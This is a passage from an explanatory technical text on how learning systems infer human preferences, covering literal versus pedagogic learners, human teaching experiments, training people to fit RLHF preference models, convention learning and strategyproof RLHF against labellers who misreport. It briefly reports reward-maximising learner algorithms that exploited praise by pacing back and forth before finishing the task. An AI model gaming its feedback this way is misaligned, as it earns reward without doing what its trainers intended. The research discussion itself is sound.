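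A demonstration from the "show" group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5. The message about teaching multiplied them by 1.14, an effect that only just reached statistical significance. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, these factors would raise accuracy to about 78% and 73%. Most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did rather than how the observer interpreted it.

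The theorem predicts that observers do worse if they mistake a literal person for a teacher. The experiment found no sign of this, because the effect of the message didn't differ detectably between the two kinds of demonstration. The message may simply have made people pay closer attention. It also raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not the demonstrator had been teaching.

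The same paper introduced the model of a teacher that Milli and Dragan later tested. In each step, the teacher values

r + κ · (b′ − b),

where r is the ordinary reward for the step, b is a literal observer's belief in the true reward function, and b′ is that belief after the step. The number κ sets how much the teacher cares about teaching. Suppose κ is 4 and the observer starts with a belief of 1/8 in each of the eight reward functions. If later rewards count in full, making the observer certain of the truth is worth 4 × 7/8 = 3.5 points. Such a teacher would step on a dangerous tile, at a cost of 2 points, if this were the only way to get the message across.

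For seven of the eight reward functions, this model described the "show" group significantly better than a model of people who aren't trying to teach. In the "do" group, it was significantly better for only one.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea behind the formula. A father who ties his daughter's shoes in front of her wants to get them tied and to teach her how to do it. He has to plan the same movements for both goals, so he may slow down, exaggerate or repeat a step. On this account, people who teach are still doing the task, so a learner that treats every movement as instruction will read too much into some of them.

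### Testing both learners on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to compare a literal learner with a pedagogic one. Each learner started by treating the eight reward functions as equally likely, updated their probabilities after every move and chose the most probable one at the end. The pedagogic learner modelled people with the formula above, using the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match human demonstrations best.

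As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with the "do" group than the literal learner did with the "show" group. Surprisingly, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic learner when both watched the "show" group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that literal learners are better for teachers. But it found no benefit from the pedagogic assumption, even though people were earning money by teaching and the model was already tuned to their behaviour, both of which should have helped.

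When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the formula exactly, the pedagogic learner did better than the literal one, in line with the theorem. So the pedagogic learner had trouble with real people because they did not follow the formula exactly.

One possible explanation is that some people in the "show" group weren't teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model described 89.7% of the "do" group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better description for only 70.0% of the "show" group. With about 30 people in each group, roughly nine who had a reason to teach looked more like people who were simply doing the task.

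A second analysis allowed each person to switch between the two styles. In its model, a person acts like a teacher with probability α at each step and like a literal person otherwise. The value that best described the whole "show" group was α = 0.5. The best values for individuals varied widely and tended to cluster into two groups, so it would be misleading to describe everyone as acting like a teacher half the time.

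Milli and Dragan then simulated these mixtures to see how much accuracy the pedagogic learner would lose.

| Simulated "show" group | Accuracy of the pedagogic learner |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the pedagogic model | about 100% |
| 70% follow it and 30% are literal | 90% |
| Everyone switches styles with α = 0.5 | 97% |
| Each person switches with their own best α | 90% |

The second and fourth rows show why variation between people matters. A person who teaches half the time still gives the learner plenty of deliberate signals, but a person who hardly teaches gives it many chances to mistake ordinary behavior for a deliberate signal.

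The literal learner's accuracy hardly changed across these mixtures. Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner would still have beaten it, but with the real demonstrations it didn't. The mixtures can therefore explain only part of the shortfall. People must also have departed from the formula in ways that hurt the pedagogic learner more than the literal one, and Milli and Dragan don't know how. They regard this as the stronger argument for a literal learner, since a designer can prepare for a known share of literal people but not for an unknown kind of teaching.

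### When better predictions give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic learner the mixture model made it no more accurate, even though that model predicts the "show" group far better than either pure model does.

Part of the reason may be how the mixture improves the predictions. Even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 gave a much better fit than a pure model. Suppose a pure model gives a probability of one in a million to a step that someone then takes. That one step lowers the model's score a lot. If 1% of the prediction comes instead from another model that gives the step a probability of 30%, the probability rises to about 0.003, some 3,000 times higher. The score improves greatly, but the learner may have learned nothing new about which colours are safe.

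Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict signals better than another and still be worse at inferring preferences. Their example has two preferences, three signals and nine observations. In kitchen terms, suppose people who want a sandwich have prepared bread twice and meat once, while people who want soup have prepared meat twice and tomatoes four times. Two models make the following predictions.

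| | Bread | Meat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Soup, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Soup, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To score the predictions, multiply the probabilities that a model gives to the nine observed signals:

- Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 64/19,683.
- Model 2 scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683.

Model 1 is four times better by this measure. It even matches the observed proportions exactly.

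Now use each model to work backwards from the signal to the recipe, with a prior of 1/2 for each recipe. Bread always means a sandwich and tomatoes always mean soup, so the models differ only on the three occasions when somebody prepared meat. Model 1 says that meat is equally likely either way and gives the true recipe a probability of 1/2 each time. Model 2 gives soup 2/3 and a sandwich 1/3. Two of the three people wanted soup, so the products are as follows:

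- Model 1 gives the true recipes a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125.
- Model 2 gives them (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

Model 2 is therefore better at inference. (The published proof has a misprint in the last exponent, which would give 8/81 and contradict the claim.)

Bayes' rule shows where the two scores come apart. For a model m, a signal d and a preference θ,

m(d | θ) · P(θ) = m(θ | d) · m(d).

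The first factor on the right is the learner's belief in the preference after seeing the signal. The second is the probability the model assigns to that signal across all preferences. A model's predictive score can rise because the second factor improves, even while the first gets worse. Model 2 gives tomatoes a probability of only 1/6, when they account for 4/9 of the signals. This makes its predictions much worse but doesn't harm its inferences, because tomatoes still imply soup under the model.

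The example also depends on a poor prior. Six of the nine observations come from people who want soup, but the learner assumes that the two recipes are equally common. Model 2 overstates how often soup-lovers prepare meat, and this error happens to compensate for the prior. With a prior of 2/3 for soup, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would again be better at inference. A designer should therefore check the prior before concluding that the model of the person is the problem. But the prior isn't always the cause, and when every available model is wrong, the best predictor may not be the best at inference.

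This is compatible with the bound from Hong and colleagues in the last section, which doesn't imply that the better of two imperfect predictors always makes the smaller error.

Designers should validate a learner by how accurately it recovers people's preferences. A designer can assign preferences to a group of people, collect their signals and set some of the people aside for testing. Each candidate learner then infers what those people wanted, and the designer compares the learners by the probability each gives to the assigned preferences, or by the reward each would earn by acting on its inferences. Setting aside all of a person's demonstrations is safer than setting aside single ones, because a learner tested on someone from its training data may benefit from having learned that person's habits.

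A designer can also fit the model of the person for inference from the start, but Milli and Dragan point out that this is much harder to compute, because changing the probability of one signal under one preference alters the learner's beliefs about all the other preferences.

### Whether people adapt to the learner they have

The coloured-tile experiment compared people who had a pupil with people who had none. It didn't vary the pupil, so it doesn't show whether people would teach differently if the pupil interpreted their signals in another way.

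In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues investigated this with a virtual dog. The dog had to walk four steps along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants responded to its moves on a scale from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

A learner can read praise as a message that the last step was correct, or it can treat praise as a reward to collect. Suppose an owner gives a dog 0.5 for each correct step along the path, nothing for a step back and 1 for entering the house. A dog that understands the message walks straight in and earns 2.5. A dog that collects rewards and has ten steps can earn 4 by going back and forth three times before it enters. With more steps, it would go back and forth more times.

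An owner trying to motivate the second kind of dog would remove this loop, for example by rewarding the dog only when it reaches the house. In the first experiment, 39 people rated separate moves by 24 different dogs, and 36 of the people created at least one profitable loop. Loops that included a punishment counted only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find them worthwhile. A repeat with 80 people gave similar results, whether the scale offered physical rewards and punishments or only praise and scolding.

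People gave different kinds of feedback. In the first experiment, 15 participants mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, perhaps because they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. The other eight fell into smaller groups. A learner that expects the first kind of feedback would misunderstand the second.

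In later experiments, people trained learners that changed in response to their feedback. Three studies of 180 people each used six algorithms. Two treated feedback as messages, and four were designed to maximise it. Participants trained a dog, or in one study a child, for ten short "days". They could teach all six to stay on the path, but people whose learner treated feedback as messages were more likely to teach it the whole task. The reward-maximising learners often stayed outside to collect more praise.

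Participants had a financial incentive to change their approach, since the instructions said that their bonus depended on how well the learner performed afterwards. A change would also have worked, because in simulations a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong moves could train all six algorithms. Yet Ho and colleagues found no evidence that participants reduced their rewards for intermediate steps when a learner was exploiting those rewards. In the first of the three studies, participants even gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that were best at exploiting them.

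These people were apparently teaching a learner they had imagined. Their communication policy was pedagogic and largely fixed. This favors designs that fit a model of the person once and keep it over designs that rely on users to discover how a system works and adjust to it. But the participants had only ten days of at most ten steps each, and nobody explained to them how the learner used their feedback. They might have adapted with more practice or a better explanation.

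An explanation from the learner may help, as it did in the card-sorting study by Callaghan and colleagues. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a dog that paces up and down gives its owner much less information than a learner that says what it has understood.

### A pilot with two robots

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which real people cooked with two virtual robots from their kitchen task. One robot modeled the person as someone who teaches, and the other modeled the person as literal. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 25, and 10 had a technical background. Each cooked four times with each robot, choosing among three ingredients while the number of possible recipes rose from two to five. The robot moved first, and the pair had only two rounds, so nobody could finish a recipe alone.

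Across all tasks, the pairs with the pedagogic robot succeeded somewhat more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pedagogic robot had a clear advantage only with five recipes. Nine participants found it easier to work with and ten preferred it. One woman felt that she and the other robot had succeeded only because some of the problems were so simple.

The design makes it hard to say what caused the difference. The researchers told participants that the pedagogic robot was a "student" that expected teaching, and that the literal one was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. The robot and its description therefore always changed together. The pedagogic robot may have interpreted the same signals better, or people may have sent it clearer signals because they thought it was a student. The description could also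 have influenced how much people liked the robot.

Participants' own accounts favour the first explanation. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one reported "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" with both. If so, she was teaching even the robot that didn't model her as a teacher. But people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately, and the reported analysis covers success rates and ratings rather than the ingredients people chose.

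The result for five recipes rests on only 12 attempts with each robot. Still, in contrast to the coloured-tile results, it suggests that a pedagogic learner can help real people when they have only a few signals for several recipes. The learner in Milli and Dragan's analysis also watched a complete demonstration before guessing, whereas the cooking robot had to act after seeing a single move. A literal learner can make up for weak inferences if it sees enough evidence, but the cooking robot had to act before it could see more.

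### A test for a new system

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and people may adapt a prompt, a rating or a correction more readily than a path across a grid. They write prompts in ordinary language, see the reply at once and can try again. A designer can measure how users of a particular system behave by varying what people believe about the learner separately from how the learner works.

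The designer first gives every participant a preference, such as a house to build or a style of summary to obtain. Participants are then divided at random into three groups:

- Group A hears that no system will learn from what they do.
- Group B hears that a system will learn from it.
- Group C also hears that the system expects them to choose examples that teach it.

In each of groups B and C, half the participants work with a literal learner and half with a pedagogic one. This separates the two explanations that the kitchen pilot could not. To avoid misleading anyone, the designer can give group C a true but general description that fits both learners, and give group B no description.

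Each person's first signal is especially informative because nobody has seen the learner react yet, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from what they heard. If group B's signals differ from group A's, people change their behaviour for a learner. If group C's differ from group B's, people also respond to a description of the learner. Over later rounds, the designer can compare people who heard the same description but worked with different learners. If their signals diverge, people are adapting to the learner itself.

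If the only difference is between groups A and B, people teach, but in much the same way for any learner. The designer could then fit one model, as long as the data come from people who know that a system is learning from them. If signals also change with the learner, the designer has to repeat the measurement after a major update to the system.

The test needs enough people to make a negative result meaningful. Suppose each person gives one signal, and the designer counts the signals that normally only a teacher would choose. If the true shares of these signals in the two groups are 35% and 61%, as in the first grid experiment, about 54 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares are 50% and 60%, the same chance requires about 385 people per group. Collecting several signals from each person would reduce these numbers,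 but not in proportion, because one person's signals tend to be similar.

The designer should also run both learners on every group's signals and compare the preferences each recovers. People who believe a system is learning may change their wording a great deal without making their wishes any clearer, while a small change, such as one extra example, may be enough for the learner to infer them.

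## Hedging, asking and adapting together

A test like this may show that some people teach and others don't, or a designer may have no time to run it. In either case, the learner can give some probability to each model, find out which one fits each person, or ask questions for which the difference doesn't matter. The designer can also try to change how people communicate.

### A belief over both models

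Suppose 60% of people in the lawn example are pedagogic, and the learner knows this share but not which kind of person it is watching. If grass is allowed, only literal people ever take the pavement, and they do so half the time, so the probability of this signal is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. If grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. From an even prior, the learner's belief that grass is allowed after a walk on the pavement is

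(0.2 × 1/2) / (0.2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/6.

This is halfway between the literal learner's 1/3 and the pedagogic learner's 0. A mixed belief is always an average of the two, weighted by how probable each kind of person is after the signal. A walk on the pavement lowers the probability that the person is pedagogic from 60% to 50%, so here the weights are equal.

The mixed learner's average squared error is 1/2 × (1/6)² + 1/10 × (5/6)² = 1/12, or about 0.083. Both pure learners average 1/10, because 60% is their break-even share. The mixed learner does less well if the designer has misjudged the share.

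| True share of pedagogic people | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner | Mixed learner that assumes 60% | Mixed learner that knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 30% | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 0.056 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |

The learner that assumes 60% beats both pure learners when the true share is between 1/3 and 9/11 (roughly 33% to 82%). Outside that range, it does at most 0.021 worse than the better pure learner. A designer who picks the wrong pure learner can lose 0.056 or 0.083 by the same comparison. A rough guess at the share is therefore enough to make hedging worthwhile here.

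The mixed learner can also correct a mistake that the pedagogic learner cannot. If the same person steps on the grass the next day, the mixed learner concludes that grass is allowed and that the person is literal.

But a hedged belief doesn't always lead to a hedged action. Suppose again that the learner gains 3 by crossing allowed grass and loses 1 by crossing forbidden grass. Crossing is worthwhile only if the learner's probability that the grass is allowed exceeds 1/4. The mixed learner puts it at 1/6, so it stays off, as the pedagogic learner would.

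A mixture can also fail when people behave in a way that neither model describes. Suppose someone always keeps to the pavement because they dislike wet shoes. Their walk gives no evidence about the rule, so the right belief is still 1/2, but any weighted average of the literal model's 1/3 and the pedagogic model's 0 is too low. If everyone behaved this way, the average squared error would be 0.25 for a learner that ignored the walk, 0.28 for the literal learner, 0.36 for the mixed one and 0.5 for the pedagogic one, so adding the pedagogic model to the literal one would make the learner worse. Some similar unmodelled behaviour may explain why a mixture did not fix the pedagogic learner when Milli and Dragan tried it on real demonstrations.

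A designer can prepare for this by including in the model some people whose signals carry no information. If 10% of people never walk on grass and the rest are split as before, the belief after a walk on the pavement rises from 0.17 to 0.22. This also weakens the inference from everybody else.

### Learning each person's style

If the learner sees the same person repeatedly, it can estimate how that person communicates. Suppose it watches someone on several lawns and later learns from signs which lawns were open to walkers. If everyone is either literal or pedagogic, someone who takes the pavement beside an open lawn must be literal. Each walk on an open lawn doubles the odds that the person is pedagogic, because a pedagogic person is twice as likely to walk on one as a literal person. Starting from 60%, the probability that the person is pedagogic rises to 75% after one such walk, 86% after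 two and 92% after three. Closed lawns provide no evidence of style, since both kinds of people avoid them.

Without the sign, style and preference are hard to separate. Someone who walks on a quarter of the lawns could be a teacher in a town where a quarter are open, or a literal person in a town where half are open. Watching more walks doesn't help if the learner doesn't know how many lawns are open. The learner needs at least a few tasks in which it knows what the person wants, such as a short tutorial with assigned goals. Even then, people may teach more carefully in a tutorial than later.

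Estimating how pedagogic each person is could help, since the people in Milli and Dragan's data differed widely in how much they taught. Milli and Dragan raise this idea and report that it makes no difference. However, the accuracy results they plot for this learner assume the same mixture for everyone, so those results don't test separate estimates. Participants also gave only about eight demonstrations each, which is little to learn a style from. A learner with more data from each person has to give recent behaviour more weight if that person's habits drift.

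### Questions that both models read the same way

The learner can avoid the problem of style by asking a question that literal and pedagogic people would answer alike. In the notation used earlier, it needs an answer d for which

p(d | θ, literal) = p(d | θ, pedagogic) for every preference θ.

The share of pedagogic people then drops out of Bayes' rule. "Is walking on the grass allowed?" meets this condition if people answer truthfully, but "Show me how to get through the park" doesn't, because the learner would again have to interpret a choice of route. The wording of a question also matters when the answer is spoken. If Bob asks how many cookies Alice ate and she says "some", he has to guess what she meant, but if he asks whether she ate them all, she can say no.

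Whether a question is worth asking depends on how uncertain the learner is. The table uses the same payoffs for crossing the lawn and shows each learner's expectations after a walk on the pavement.

| Learner | Belief that grass is allowed | Expected payoff without asking | Expected payoff with an answer | Most it would pay to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Mixed, assuming 60% | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
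| Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pedagogic learner never asks because it is already certain, even though it may be wrong. The mixed learner would have stayed off the grass as well, but it still has enough doubt to ask. Hedging is more useful when the learner can act on its doubts.

A learner can also "ask" by changing the situation, for example by giving the person a destination across the lawn, so that the pavement is a detour. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person will do it to save time, and a pedagogic person will do it to save time and to teach. If it is forbidden, both will take the pavement. The learner can therefore infer the rule from the route without knowing which kind of person it is watching.

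*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that shapes situations in this way. In one example, a person walks through a maze to a target that only they know, and the learner decides which doors to unlock. The learner commits to its choice at the start of each episode, the person responds, and each layout can reveal something new about the target. In random problems and purpose-built mazes, this learner estimated rewards much better than standard IRL did from a fixed environment.

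The person in Kleine Büning and colleagues' model pursues the reward in whatever maze they face, sometimes with Boltzmann errors, and doesn't teach. The researchers vary the maze to gain more information, but a designer could also use the same method to make teachers and literal people behave alike. An informative maze may inconvenience the person, though, because locked doors can delay them.

Questions and well-chosen situations remove only the uncertainty about people's communication style. People may still misunderstand a question or not yet know the answer, like diners who haven't tried every dish.

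### Changing how people communicate

Instead of changing the model, a designer can try to get people to behave as it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people would follow a given rule when comparing two short pieces of behaviour. One rule, partial return, adds up the rewards within each piece. The other, regret, measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win does well by partial return but badly by regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

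Participants first learned to drive a vehicle around a grid. Each move cost at least 1 point, a coin was worth 1, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. They then compared pairs of routes, most of them three steps long. The researchers tried to influence these comparisons in three ways:

- They displayed each route's score under the target rule.
- They trained people to calculate the target rule and apply it, with feedback on practice pairs. In a further experiment, people trained on the vehicle game and then compared routes in a spaceship game with different rewards.
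- They reworded the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often the target rule correctly predicted people's choices.

| Method | Target rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying scores | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
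| Displaying scores | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases in the table are statistically significant. The regret rule didn't carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. Displaying scores is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the rewards.

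Rewording the question takes the least effort of these methods, but it can backfire. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to weigh a route's rewards together with the prospects from where it ended. The question didn't significantly increase agreement with that rule, but it significantly shifted people's choices towards regret.

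The groups were small, with about 40 people each for the displayed scores and nine or ten each for the other methods. Most people made about 50 choices, and the statistical tests treat each choice as separate evidence, so they probably overstate the certainty. The researchers also replaced people who failed a check of their understanding of the game. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the two groups may have differed in more than their training. Trained people also answered a question that named the rule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the wording.

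Better conformity usually helped the learner infer rewards that led to good driving. The exception was training in partial return when people stayed in the same game, where the learner did comparatively badly even though people followed the rule. The researchers trace this at least partly to the choice of routes. If two routes both have three steps, adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The learner may then fail to learn that moving loses points, and drive around forever instead of finishing. Pairs in which one route ends early can resolve this, but the data contained too few of the right kind. The learner improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with artificial answers.

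A more basic objection is that training shapes the people whose preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In their experiment, they could assume the preferences stayed the same because they had specified the rewards for participants. When people bring their own preferences, a designer who sees their answers fit the model better can't tell whether they have become clearer about what they want or have learned to ignore part of it.

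The participants' own views suggest that this could happen. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained in regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, while those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. The partial-return training told people not to favour a route because it might lead to a higher score later. That is harmless if the learner can work out the later consequences for itself. But training people in a rule that leaves out something they care about would remove that information from the data while making the model look more accurate.

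A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a rule that people tend to follow anyway. In every experiment in the table, the control group's choices fitted regret better than partial return, so training in regret had less to change. Telling people about the learner can also have side effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm.

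The designer can instead give the learner a simple rule and tell people what it is. On the lawn, the rule might be "I will treat the grass as forbidden until I see someone walk on it." The pedagogic learner already interprets people this way, but announcing the rule makes the pedagogic assumption more accurate, because a person who would otherwise have chosen at random now has a reason to step on the grass. Some people will miss or forget the announcement, so the learner should still allow for literal walkers.

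### Why two good policies can fail together

An announced rule works because one party chooses it and tells the other. If each has to work out a rule separately, both can choose good rules and still fail because the rules don't match.

Suppose a person who wants either soup or a sandwich can ring a bell once or twice to tell the learner which. They could ring once for soup and twice for a sandwich, or the other way round. Either convention always produces the right meal if the learner follows it too. If the person uses one and the learner the other, the meal is always wrong, which is worse than guessing, even though each is using a strategy that would be optimal with a matching partner.

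The number of conventions grows quickly. Ten dishes and ten equally convenient signals allow 10!, or 3,628,800, perfect conventions. If each party picks one at random, any given order has a 1 in 10 chance of producing the right dish, which is no better than guessing without signals.

Adapting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the person and the learner both notice the mistake with the bell and both switch, they still disagree. They succeed if only one of them switches.

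Sometimes the task itself favours one convention. In the cooking example, preparing tomatoes is a natural signal for soup because soup needs tomatoes, and using them to signal a sandwich would waste a turn. In the earlier computer example, the task favours neither meaning, since choosing the first computer could just as well mean "CPU" as "GPU".

### Learning a convention over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues present algorithms that a human and an assistant can use to learn a convention. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. It then sees their shared reward, between 0 and 1.

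To measure their success, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned).

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over the whole sequence of preferences. Regret is α times that pair's total minus what the human and assistant earned, so a larger α sets a higher standard. If the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and the human and assistant earned 450, their regret is 350 when α = 1 and about 56 when α = 0.632.

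The algorithms achieve their guarantee with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The pair's average reward is therefore at least about 63% of the best pair's, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The missing 37% arises because a good pair of policies is hard to find, even for a planner that controls both parties. With ten preferences and four actions each, there are 4¹⁴ pairs, or about 268 million. The planner avoids checking them all by first working with fractional choices, then rounding them at random to real ones. Suppose soup needs a certain response from the assistant, and each of k human actions is linked to that response with a weight of 1/k. The weights sum to 1, so the fractional calculation counts soup as fully available. After independent rounding, the chance that at least one action leads to soup is only 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. This is 75% for two actions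 and 65% for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

No efficient algorithm can improve on this guarantee in general unless RP = NP, which would make a large class of problems that researchers consider intractable easy. The proof uses games in which the human's actions serve only as signals. With k signals, the human can draw at most k different responses from the assistant, so the best pair has to use the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is hard even to approximate beyond a factor of 1 − 1/e. The result concerns the worst case in large games, and a computer can still check every pair in a small kitchen.

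### A steady human and an attentive assistant

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve the coordination problem by giving the human and the assistant different jobs. The human runs the planner, which chooses policies for both, and follows the human's policy. The planner changes its choice relatively rarely, so between changes the assistant faces a person with a fixed policy. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have worked, and it adjusts when the human's policy changes.

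The assistant has to adjust quickly. The paper's theorem requires low tracking regret, which means the assistant must keep up with a best policy that changes several times. This is a stronger condition than "no-regret", which the abstract suggests is enough and which usually means eventually doing about as well as the best single policy. An assistant that gave its whole history equal weight could keep following an old convention long after the human had dropped it.

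With this division of labour, regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the parties agree on a code before they start, regret grows like T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors.

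The code lets the human announce each change of policy. As an alarm, they play a random sequence of actions that both parties know. They then spell out the assistant's new policy action by action. With four actions each and a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 rounds and spelling out the policy takes four.

All these guarantees require that preferences don't react to what the pair has done. If they do, regret may grow in proportion to T under any algorithm. With three preferences and two signals, for example, an adversary can limit the pair to an average of 1/2 per round when the best pair in hindsight would earn at least 2/3. A diner who tires of whatever the assistant has learned to serve could cause a milder version of this.

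The human's algorithm requires far more than a real person could do. The person would have to know the reward for every combination of actions under every preference, and solve an optimisation problem with random sampling after each round. They would also have to follow the resulting policy even when another action looked better at the time and, in the faster version, spend whole rounds on alarms. Software could do the calculations, but only if it knew the person's preferences, which the assistant is trying to learn.

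The changes are also guaranteed to be rare only in very long games. For four actions each and a million rounds, the proof allows an average of up to √(4 × 4 × 1,000,000) × ln(1,000,000), or about 55,000, changes of policy. That is one every 18 rounds, and an assistant needs 16 rounds just to try each response to each action once. If announcing each change took 24 rounds, the announcements would take 1.3 million rounds, more than the whole game. The faster guarantee is therefore uninformative at this scale, though the algorithms may do much better in practice because these figures are upper limits. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

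The assistant's half is more practical because the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round. But a chatbot would usually have to get that reward from the person, perhaps as a rating, and would then need a model of how people rate.

People may provide the necessary stability without planning to. In the dog-training experiments, they hardly changed their feedback even when the dog was exploiting it. A tracking assistant could learn to respond well to such people, and would notice if their habits changed. But the 63% guarantee would no longer apply, because nobody would be searching for a good convention, and the pair could settle on a poor one. The assistant could propose a better one, as with the announced rule for the lawn, and keep to it while people learn. This is harder if a company changes how its assistant interprets people with every update, because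 users then have to track the assistant's changes.

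## When the person gains by misleading the learner

The person in an assistance game has no reason to deceive the learner, because both receive the same reward. A person can have a reason to deceive it when one learner serves several people who want different things, even if each person reports only their own preferences.

Suppose three colleagues want their office at 18, 20 and 22 degrees. A learner asks each for their preferred temperature and sets the thermostat to the average. If all three are honest, it chooses 20. But the third colleague can get 22 by claiming to want 28, since (18 + 20 + 28) / 3 = 22. The lie is only about that colleague's own preference, but it makes the office too warm for the other two.

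RLHF pools people's votes, so it gives labellers a similar opportunity to mislead the learner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more consistently a labeller chooses an answer, the stronger the preference the learner infers. Labellers can therefore exaggerate a real preference by hiding their doubts and always choosing the answer they favour.

A learning method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write J_i for the reward that person i really gets from the finished system. The condition is

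J_i(honest report, others' reports) ≥ J_i(any other report, others' reports)

for every person and every combination of other people's reports. A thermostat that used the median would satisfy it in the office. The median of 18, 20 and 28 is still 20, and the third colleague could move it only by asking for less than 20, which would make them worse off.

### A lie that pays

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing forms of RLHF fail this test. One of their examples uses MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to give the worst-off labeller as much reward as possible. Suppose it has to choose between two answers. Answer A scores 1/2 for both detail and warmth, while answer B scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for warmth. Labeller 1 cares only about detail, and labeller 2 gives each feature a weight of 1/2.

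| Report (weight on detail, weight on warmth) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 2, honest (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeller 1, false (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |

If both labellers are honest, the worst-off labeller gets 1/2 from A and 3/8 from B, so the method picks A. If labeller 1 pretends to hate warmth, the worst-off labeller appears to get 0 from A and still 3/8 from B, so the method picks B. Labeller 1's real return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeller 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The total return goes up, but the lie defeats the method's aim of protecting the worst-off labeller.

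These figures assume that the learner always gives the same answer. If it could alternate, the same lie would lead it to give B 4/7 of the time, and labeller 1 would earn about 0.64. A more extreme report would bring this closer to 3/4.

A learner that maximises total reward is also vulnerable to lies. Suppose labeller 2 cares only about warmth. With honest reports, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 3/4. After the same lie, A appears to be worth only 1/2, so the learner picks B and labeller 2 gets nothing. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, one labeller eliminates almost all of the reward by falsely claiming to strongly value a feature nobody values. The example is extreme because one labeller can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined.

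People can also lie about which answer is better. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a reward model that pools votes from people with different tastes can act like a Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose three labellers rank A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who prefer B pretend to rank A below C, which all five think is the worst, A drops to 6 and B wins.

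### Limits from voting theory

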